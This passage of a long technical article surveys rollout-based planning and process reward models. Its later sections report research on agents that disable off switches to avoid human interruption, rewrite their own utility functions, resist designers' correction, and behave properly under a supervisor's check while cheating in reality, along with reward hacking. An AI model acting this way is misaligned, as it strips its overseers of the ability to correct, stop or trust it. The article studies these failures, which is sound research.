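DipNet then played the same positions with a language model simulating the game by predicting the board after each phase. The model received either every player's orders or only the agent's, in which case it had to predict the other players' orders. Finally, the researchers replayed the agent's orders in the real engine. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B had been trained on 20,000 Diplomacy examples, half of which included every player's orders, while the GPT-6 models were only prompted.

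| Simulator | Other players' orders | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | given | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | given | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | given | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | given | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | not given | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | not given | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | not given | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | not given | 83.6% | 39.8% |

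DipNet chose the agent's orders throughout, and counting supply centres takes no judgement, so the errors must come from the predicted boards. When the models had to predict the opponents' moves, three of the four estimated the agent's success rate at about 83%, compared with 65% in the real game. The plans did much worse than that when replayed. Replaying is a harsh test, because the agent can't change its orders when the real board differs from the predicted one. An agent that planned again after each phase would probably do better.

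Ni and colleagues also separated the two parts of the simulator's job by asking models to predict the opponents' orders for one phase and letting the engine work out the result. Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 22.9% of the time alone and 23.4% with the engine's help. When it received the opponents' real orders, it was right 65.1% of the time. Nearly all of the gap between 22.9% and 65.1% therefore comes from predicting the other players. GPT-6-Sol also had trouble with the rules. Its accuracy was 11.9% alone, 17.1% with the engine and 40.5% with the real orders.

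More data mostly helped Qwen3-8B learn the rules. Increasing the number of examples from 20,000 to 320,000 raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 93.8% when it had all the orders, but only from 20.8% to 24.4% when it had just the agent's orders.

Poor predictions of opponents also make comparisons between plans less reliable. In some tests, the researchers changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board. When the two Qwen models weren't given the opponents' orders, they predicted a difference in 52% and 60% of these cases, partly because they could imagine different moves by the opponents for each option. When they were given the same real orders for both options, the rates fell to 33% and 29%. An agent could get some of this benefit by predicting the opponents' orders once and using that prediction for every option, although the prediction might still be wrong.

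The agent gained almost nothing from using a simulator to choose among candidate orders unless it knew the opponents' orders. With more candidates, the predicted gain of the chosen candidate kept rising, but its real gain did not. This is the same selection effect that makes planners favour options their simulators overrate.

An agent that plans a conversation has a similar problem, because it must predict how the other person will respond. If a simulated customer agrees more readily than a real one, plans that rely on persuasion look too good. The Diplomacy experiments don't measure this, since the opponents were programs that didn't negotiate. In a separate test on human games with negotiation, a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B predicted the next board no better with the agent's messages (18.2%) than without them (18.3%).

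### When the simulator is exact

A perfect simulator doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in Sokoban. The agents could decide when to use the copy.

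| Model | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Share of tasks where the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

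Six of the nine models did worse with the copy, and only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one or two points. The copy always showed the true result, so simulator error can't explain the declines. But the agents still had to choose which actions to simulate and how to interpret the results. Qian and colleagues found that they often looped or kept replanning without making progress. They also tended to test a single guess instead of comparing alternatives, whereas RAP and WebDreamer force the model to compare them.

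Requiring agents to simulate before every action lowered success further. But in the published procedure, simulated and real actions count towards the same step limit, so some agents may have run out of steps. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and given the improvement in the GPT-5 models, newer ones might use simulators better.

Agents may also need information that simulated futures don't provide. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes but can't see the blind spot. A few simulated lane changes may all go well, but a simulator that reports its uncertainty about the blind spot gives the driver a reason to check it first.

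They tested this in three text-based games with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent looking for an egg, for instance, could request a list of possible locations with their probabilities. The full system also checked whether each proposed action was valid. It outperformed the plain agent in every combination tested, while validity checks alone sometimes made no difference. Sonnet gained little in the two games it already played almost perfectly, but much more in the third.

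These results show what accurate beliefs can add, but they don't show what an agent could learn by itself, because Kumar and colleagues wrote the belief rules by hand using knowledge of how each game places its objects. In one task, Sonnet ran out of steps looking for an egg in ordinary kitchen places. With the list of possible locations, it found the egg in the garbage can.

### Underestimating the work that remains

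An agent also needs to predict how efficiently it will work. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget limit on Sokoban, web-style search questions, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run up to every intermediate turn and asked the same model how much more budget it would need to finish. Depending on the task, the budget was in tokens, turns, or a combination of money, time and warehouse space. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

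The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In all 20 model-environment pairings, estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Such an estimate resembles a rollout with a default policy that works faster than the agent does. The test can't show whether this is the cause, because a model may also misjudge how the environment will respond. Underestimation changes the choice between two plans only if it is larger for one of them. It matters more directly when the agent has to decide whether to continue. Stopping as soon as a model declared a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

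Training improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at telling feasible Sokoban tasks from impossible ones from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the amount was harder, and after further reinforcement learning, only 47% of the model's predicted ranges contained the true figure.

### Training agents to look ahead

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, let an agent decide at each turn how many steps to simulate. The simulator is a language model trained on recorded interactions with the task. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent based on Qwen3-8B completed 41.4% of tasks without any training of its own, compared with 28.6% for RAP. RAP did better on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, by 27.1% to 19.9%. The two methods also use different simulators, because RAP makes its predictions with the original model.

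After training, the agent completed 88.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 82.1% for the best competing method. Most of this gain seems to depend on the last training stage, reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts. Without that stage, the agent completed 71.4%, barely more than the 70.7% completed by an agent that only imitated experts and didn't look ahead. The main comparison doesn't include an agent with the same reinforcement learning but no lookahead, so it can't show how much the simulations contributed.

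The simulator's predictions became less accurate with each further step, and agents with a fixed lookahead did best with three steps. The trade-off was similar in WebDreamer, where one step was best.

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to do without a separate simulator. Before acting, it writes a short forecast of what will happen and a probability q that its plan will succeed. Part of its reward is

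I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest when q = p. The agent's own later actions determine I, so this rewards an estimate of how well the agent will really do, including its later mistakes.

Teaching the model only the format of such forecasts did not work. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 37.4% on a set of search questions with forecasts and 38.2% without them. When the model was first trained on a much larger dataset with forecasts throughout, adding the format raised its score from 39.9% to 41.8%.

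The complete method reached 50.6%, compared with 49.1% for the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the scores were 29.5% and 28.4%. The gains in final answers are small, and these scores don't measure how often the stated probabilities were right. The reward also depends only on the plans the agent carries out, so if a wrong estimate leads it to reject a plan, that estimate may never be corrected.

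## What goes wrong when rollouts grade the steps of a model's reasoning?

Rollouts can also provide training data for language models. When a model writes a long solution to a maths problem, a program can check the final answer, but the answer doesn't show which steps helped. A process reward model scores every step, and these scores can help choose among several solutions or serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training a process reward model takes many labelled steps, and paying people to label them is expensive.

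Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labels with rollouts, an idea they took from Monte Carlo tree search. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a language model, the completer, finish it N times. The step then gets one of two labels:

soft label = (number of correct final answers) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one final answer is correct, otherwise 0

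The completer is the default policy, and the soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of that policy's value. There is no simulator error, because a step only adds text to the solution. But the policy gap can be large. The label measures how well the completer does from that step, while the people training the model may want to know whether the step is correct, or how well a different model would do.

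Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The labels were useful even though many of them can be wrong. Reinforcement learning with the resulting step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Scoring only whole solutions raised it to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

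### Strong completers repair mistakes, weak ones add them

One example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The table shows how often two imaginary completers might reach 47 from a correct and an incorrect partial solution.

| Partial solution | Strong completer | Weak completer |
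|---|---|---|
| "Add 33 and 20, then subtract the overlap" (correct) | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| "Add 33 and 20, which gives 53" (wrong) | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The strong completer usually corrects the double counting, so the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.875. The weak completer miscounts the overlap every time, so the correct step gets 0. With hard labels, both steps count as correct under the strong completer and wrong under the weak one.

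A completion can also reach the right answer without correcting an earlier mistake. If a solution counts 34 multiples of 3 and the completer then finds 7 numbers in the overlap, the result is 34 + 20 − 7 = 47. The two mistakes cancel, and the wrong count of 34 gets credit for a correct answer.

More completions make hard labels more lenient. If the completer repairs a wrong step with probability q, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, where N is the number of completions. For q = 0.1, this is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency when they checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions, but less often with more.

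*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied both kinds of error using ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. On problems the completers rarely solved, their labels tended to place the first error too early. A more capable completer often placed the first error too late on problems it usually solved, because it could repair the mistake.

Ding and colleagues make labels from different completers comparable by dividing the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. If a weak completer solves a problem 20% of the time and still does so after a correct step, the label rises from 0.2 to 1. But if a strong completer solves a problem 90% of the time and still succeeds 80% of the time after a wrong step, the wrong step's label also rises, from 0.8 to 0.89. They therefore use the rescaled labels only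 close to the point where completions stop succeeding.

A larger completer doesn't necessarily give better labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with human labels on PRM800K, a set of solutions to competition problems. The models' labels matched the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while two maths models with 1.5 billion parameters each reached about 66%.

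Xie and colleagues then had another language model look for completions that succeeded only by correcting the step being graded, and counted these as failures. Agreement with people rose to between 67% and 71%. This filter can't help when a completer fails after a correct step, since a failed completion doesn't show where the mistake was.

### Labels from completions, judges and people

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on labels from completions, from a language model that judged each step directly, and from people. They tested each model in two ways. First, they used its scores to select one of eight solutions, and the table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct. Second, they had it find the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions or recognise that there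 was none, and the score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best of eight | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Completions, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even though there were fewer of them than of any other kind. Labels from the new completions were slightly better for choosing answers, but none of the four models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

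The order changes because choosing an answer only requires predicting whether it is right, which is close to what completions measure. A model can predict this well and still miss bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 521 solutions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step. Averaged over four sets of problems, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

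Completion labels also did worse as problems got harder. On GSM8K, the model trained on new completions scored 74.0 at finding errors, against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, a much harder set, it scored 19.8 against 44.3. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41% of flawless solutions, compared with 97% for the model trained on the judge's labels for the same data. One would expect this if completers often failed after correct steps.

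Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping only solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, but a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With more data, the same approach produced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 73.5 at finding errors and 67.6 at choosing answers, finally beating the majority vote at the second task.

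Researchers disagree about whether a step score should measure correctness. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a partial solution as wrong once it contains an error, whatever comes next. Xie and colleagues also argue that correctness shouldn't depend on who continues the solution. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue against scoring steps by correctness, because their goal is to get more correct final answers. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer, and penalising them could make it less likely to find one. The choice depends on the purpose, since someone checking a proof needs to know about a wrong step even if the model always recovers from it.

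### Measuring progress with a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues score a step by how much it changes the chance of success:

A^μ(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s)

Here μ is the prover, a separate policy that completes the solutions. This difference, called the advantage, removes the credit for progress made before the step. For example, a step that lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 has a higher value than one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50, but a lower advantage. Setlur and colleagues reward the model they want to improve, π, with

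Q^π(s,a) + α·A^μ(s,a)

where α sets the weight of the prover's assessment.

A prover is useful only if its chance of success differs between good and bad steps. Suppose π succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% of the time after a bad one. We can make a stronger prover by letting π try K times and keeping a correct answer if there is one. If π succeeds with probability q on each try, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K.

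| Attempts (K) | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.185 | 0.405 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.806 | 0.193 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With 128 attempts, the prover almost always succeeds, so both steps look equally good. A very weak prover almost always fails, so the steps are also hard to tell apart. If it succeeds 0.2% of the time after the good step and 0.05% after the bad one, the difference is only 0.15 percentage points. As with default policies in Go, a more skilled prover doesn't always lead to better choices.

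The prover must also roughly agree with π about which steps are good. Setlur and colleagues prove that a small training update improves π by an amount at least proportional to the average, over states, of

Var[A^μ(s,a)] + E[A^μ(s,a)·A^π(s,a)]

where π chooses the actions. The variance is large when the prover distinguishes between π's possible steps. The other term is negative when the prover tends to favour steps that are bad for π. The proof assumes exact values, whereas the main experiments use a trained model to predict the advantages.

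In those experiments, Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters solved MATH problems. The search kept the most promising partial solutions and extended them step by step. For the smallest model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself. In reinforcement learning, the smallest model was the best prover for both models that Setlur and colleagues trained.

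Search with these scores was over 8% more accurate than ranking solutions with an outcome reward model, which scores only complete solutions. It was also 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, adding the advantages raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone and made training five to six times as sample-efficient.

A model trained with the prover's value instead of its advantage began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often went on to get the problem wrong. A strong prover could still solve the problem after this empty step, so the step had a high value. The step's advantage would have been about zero, because the prover was just as likely to succeed before it.

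### Completions by the model in training

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) removes one source of bias by using the current model to generate the completions. PPO normally estimates step values with a value network, but VinePPO averages the rewards of nine fresh completions from every step. A training update needs the value of the current policy, so completions from that policy introduce no policy mismatch for this purpose. The estimates are still noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the standard error with nine completions is about 0.17.

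Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 completions from each step to check the estimates. They also tested whether each method could identify the best of five possible next steps. PPO's value network did little better than chance for most of training, even though a standard measure of its overall fit looked good. VinePPO identified the best step much more often.

Generating the completions makes each round of training up to five times slower, but each round improves the model more. On MATH, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and about two thirds with a 7-billion-parameter model. It also ended with higher accuracy than PPO or GRPO, a method that rewards every part of a solution equally.

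Setlur and colleagues point out that using the current model as the prover gives the same expected training update as rewarding only final answers. VinePPO's gains must therefore come from more reliable updates, since it avoids the value network's errors and reduces noise. Setlur and colleagues argue that a separate prover should help more, but they base this on theory and an artificial example rather than a direct comparison with VinePPO on maths problems.

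Fresh completions also keep up with a model as it improves. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model once, and it became less useful after reinforcement learning improved the model it scored. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among 256 solutions by reward model score solved 37.3% of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the scores solved 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

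But an accurate estimate of what the current model can do may be a poor guide to what it could learn. If a step leads to a better method that the model can't yet carry out, the model's completions from that step fail and the step scores low. The same happens to the first diamond in the three-cards game. Such a step scores higher when the prover gets four attempts, as long as the model succeeds occasionally.

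### Longer tasks and newer models

Restarting a maths solution from any step only requires the text so far. Restarting an agent that uses websites or other software may also require restoring its environment, and its runs can be much longer. In *Back to the Definition*, Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider sampling N − 1 extra continuations from every step of N runs, each T steps long. This takes N(N − 1)T continuations, or 2,800 for eight runs of 50 steps. They consider this too much computation for training on long tasks.

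The usual alternative is to give every step in a run the same credit, based on the final result. This rewards mistakes in successful runs and penalises good steps in failed ones. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, assigning credit to individual turns is still an open problem.

Yao and colleagues estimate step values from the existing runs by grouping runs that pass through the same state. If three of four runs through a state succeed, its value is 0.75 (ignoring discounting). An action that leads from there to a state with a value of 0.25 then gets a score of −0.5, even in a run that later recovers and succeeds. This method outperformed GRPO on several sets of agent tasks. It depends on recognising when two states are the same, which is harder when the state is a long text than when the environment supplies an exact description.

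These values still depend on the agent that produced the runs. *TreeHCA* (2026), a method for search agents, defines each step's chance of success under the policy that collected the data. *ProcessThinker* (2026) also grades partial solutions by how often the model itself can finish them.

With newer models, the labels therefore still depend on the completer, though the direction of the errors may change. The comparisons with human labels used Qwen2.5, Llama 3 or older models, so they don't show how accurate rollout labels are for the leading models of late 2026. A more capable completer should fail less often after correct steps but recover from more wrong ones, so its labels are more likely to be too high than too low.

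## Should a plan assume that the agent will act well later?

A rollout label depends on who finishes the solution. An agent that chooses its own next action has to finish the job itself, and a planner can judge that action either by the best that could follow (Q*) or by what the agent will in fact do afterwards (Q^μ). Two classic reinforcement learning algorithms differ in exactly this respect. Both store an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action, and after each step they move it towards a target:

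Q-learning: r + γ·max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes in s′

Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if the agent chose it at random to explore.

### Walking along a cliff

In cliff walking, a standard textbook example, the agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. A cliff runs along the bottom edge between the two corners. Each step gives a reward of -1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of -100 and puts the agent back at the start. One time in ten, the agent picks its move at random.

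The online tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* lists 13 steps for the shortest route, which runs along the edge, and about 17 for a safe route through the upper part of the grid. Without random moves, these routes would score −13 and about −17. Q-learning learns the edge route, and Sarsa learns the safe one.

A random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so the agent has a 2.5% risk of falling at each of the ten squares beside the cliff. On the edge route, it falls in about a quarter of its attempts and scores about −50 per episode. On the safe route, it scores about −22. Q-learning's estimate of −13 would be right if the agent never moved at random, but it does so while exploring.

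The edge route is four steps shorter than the safe route, but an agent on its exposed squares loses about 250ε points, where ε is the share of random moves. The edge route is therefore better only when ε is below about 1.6%. If the agent gradually stops exploring, both algorithms end up taking the edge route. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives a similar example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where even the best route may be dangerous if the robot still explores.

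### A drink that changes the later policy

The cliff walker slips equally often on either route. In other problems, an action changes how well the agent will act later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple example called whisky and gold. The agent walks across a small grid to a gold coin worth 50 points and loses 1 point for each step. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points, but after drinking it, the agent moves at random 90% of the time.

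Drinking the whisky would be a net gain of 5 points if the agent could still walk straight afterwards, but it wanders around and loses a point with every step. Observing whether it has drunk the whisky doesn't help an agent that uses Q-learning, because the Q-learning target assumes that the best move comes next, even in the drunken states. More experience therefore doesn't correct the estimate.

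Leike and colleagues tested this with Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning agent. Rainbow drank the whisky when trained with the Q-learning update but learned to walk around it when trained with Sarsa's. They also report that Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its targets included three steps of real experience instead of one. Those steps contain some of the agent's drunken moves, so the target is no longer calculated as if the agent played perfectly right after drinking.

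Language models can make the same mistake if they don't know what the drink does. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, told Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash only that the flask was an item worth 5 points. With a fixed prompt, both took it every time and scored about 1. After three attempts, the models could review the results and revise their own instructions. They learned from the rewards alone to walk around the flask, and from then on they scored 44.

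*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports better results without any training. Four models averaged between 43.8 and 47.9, with an estimated maximum of about 45. But the prompts didn't mention the rewards, so they gave the models no stated reason to drink the whisky. The highest average also exceeds the 44 points that the sober route earns in Gallego's version, which suggests that the model with that average sometimes drank. The scores therefore don't show that the models predicted a loss of control.

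### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own program could completely change its later policy and even the goal by which it judges results. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways to value an action that may include such an edit. The agent's present utility function, which scores what happens, is u_now, and its present policy is π. The utility function and policy it will have after the action are u_next and π_next.

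Hedonistic: Q = E[ u_next + γ·(value of continuing with π) ]

Ignorant: Q = E[ u_now + γ·(value of continuing with π) ]

Realistic: Q = E[ u_now + γ·(value of continuing with π_next) ]

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. A hedonistic agent types the command because it evaluates future outcomes with the utility function it will have at that time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the new function gives the maximum discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, whatever happens on the board.

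An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes that it will keep following its present policy even if it edits its utility function. It is therefore indifferent to the edit and may make it by accident. Any small bonus, such as the 5 points for whisky, is enough to make it choose the edit. A realistic agent predicts that it would stop trying to win at chess after the edit, which is a loss by its present goal, so it leaves its utility function alone.

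Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, it will still act optimally by its original goal after switching policies, in the situations it actually reaches. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covers agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a result also holds for ignorant agents, so it doesn't rule out harmful self-modifications when two options tie.

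The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do. Under the theorem, the agent also protects its original goal even if that goal is wrong, so a realistic agent resists designers who want to correct it. If the design lets the agent's goal change as it learns what people want, the agent has a reason to switch off that learning. It may also switch off exploration, because exploring usually lowers its expected score. The proof also doesn't rule out that the agent tampers with the chess program so that it reports wins.

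### When a human interrupts

Accurate predictions about later actions can also give an agent a reason to avoid human control. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

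They also give an example with exact values. With γ = 0.5, one action earns 0.9 at every step, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Another earns 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but leads through a state where a human may step in and force a move worth 0. If that happens at least half the time, the total is at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

An agent that counts the interruptions takes the 1.8 and never enters the state where anyone could interrupt it.

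Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, not as part of the environment. They want the agent to learn as if it will never be interrupted again. Q-learning can learn this way because its target doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next. The agent still has to try every action often enough, so some interruptions must fail to take effect early in training. Sarsa learns to avoid interruptions, but a small change fixes this by making its target use the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the human imposed.

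Leike and colleagues tested interruption in another gridworld. On the direct route to the goal, the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which leaves it stuck until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can prevent this by pressing a button, but reaching the button makes the route longer. The direct route scores 42 without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −29, while the route past the button always scores 38. A2C, which learns from its own policy's results, pressed the button. Rainbow with the Q-learning update did not.

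So the same assumption makes an agent drink the whisky and leave the off switch alone. Leike and colleagues attributed the whisky result to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about another one (off-policy). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that this is the wrong distinction. They split Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, into two versions and tested both on simplified forms of the same problems.

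| Algorithm | Later actions it assumes | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best ones | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The ones it intends | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The ones that really happen | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None (it compares whole policies by total reward) | Yes | No |

In another of their tests, the agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either place. But whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

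Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose reality, try to cheat there and get caught, averaging −2.6. Empirical Sarsa predicts that it would be caught in reality, so it cheats in the simulation instead and averages 0.6. An honest agent would average 1.8. Evolution strategies average 2.7 by learning to behave properly in the simulation and cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest scores may be preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

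A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both gridworlds by choosing which action the training data record. Suppose a drunk agent tries to go right but goes left. If the data record "left", Q-learning learns what going left does, but its value estimates still assume that the agent can go right. If the data record "right", it learns that trying to go right often fails, and it avoids the drink. For interruptions, the data should record the imposed action, as they did for Rainbow.

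An agent can also leave an off switch alone for reasons unrelated to these assumptions. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of the models Çağatan and Zhao tested, scored very well on a similar test, but its written reasoning misidentified the interruption square as an object to collect.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have debated the same choice as a question about what people ought to do. Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) made Professor Procrastinate the best-known example. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write the review,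 the student gets no offer. She can write the review, but if she agrees, she will put it off and never do it.

Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course available to her. Actualists say she ought to decline, because declining leads to a better result given what she would actually do. If agreeing and following through is worth 1, declining is worth 0.5, and agreeing without following through is worth 0, a possibilist values agreeing at 1 and an actualist values it at 0.

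The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can bring about the worst outcome. Possibilism implies that the professor ought to agree to write the review even if she won't write it and the student would die without it. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write the review.

Actualism seems too lenient, since the professor escapes a duty just by being unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, but under actualism he should kill one person today.

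Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they partly accept this objection. As *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains, they separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare. Among complete plans, the best is to agree and write the review. Among first steps alone, the best is to decline. The professor can't follow both recommendations, but if she did write the review, agreeing would lead to a review, and she would no longer have a duty to decline. The drawback is that we can't infer that she ought to agree from the fact that she ought to agree and write the review.

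A search program can also give either answer. With enough lookahead, it compares complete plans and finds "agree, then write". With one step of lookahead and a default policy that procrastinates, it declines. The longer plan is useful only if the program will stick to it. Securitism, a middle position in the debate, counts a later action as an option only if the agent can make sure of it now. A program that stores a plan and carries it out unchanged can often do that, but one that chooses again at every step may not be able to.

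### Prediction and learning

To predict what will happen after an action, an agent should use the policy it will really follow. If it does, the cliff walker stays away from the edge and the student gets a job. But the agent then has to forecast its own behaviour, and language models tend to overestimate their chances of success. A consistent forecast may not even exist. Langlois and Everitt construct a problem where someone intervenes only if the agent is certain to choose a particular action. The intervention makes another action better, but if the agent always chooses that one instead, nobody intervenes and the first is better again. They prove that no mixture of the two actions is consistent either.

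Planning around an accurate forecast of one's own later play can also discourage improvement. An unreliable player of the three-cards game is right to open with a heart, but a player who always opens that way never practises the harder plan.

Assuming the best later actions is often more useful for learning. Q-learning can learn a good policy from clumsy or interrupted behaviour, and it still assigns high values to good plans that the agent can't yet carry out reliably. This works well if mistakes during training do little harm and the agent will eventually be able to follow the policy it learns. Neither condition holds for a robot on a real cliff, and the second doesn't hold for an agent that has drunk the whisky.

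Assuming perfect later play can also hide the value of improving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who could give money to charity tomorrow but will do so only if he spends tonight reading moral philosophy. Possibilism permits him to play video games instead, because he could still donate afterwards. A planner that assumes perfect later play makes the same mistake. It assigns no value to practice because its estimates already assume the skill that practice would provide.

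An agent can use optimal values to guide what it practises in a simulator, and the values of its current policy to guide what it does where a mistake would do serious harm. Interruptions are an exception, because an accurate forecast of them gives the agent a reason to press the button.

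## Can the bias change what an agent pursues?

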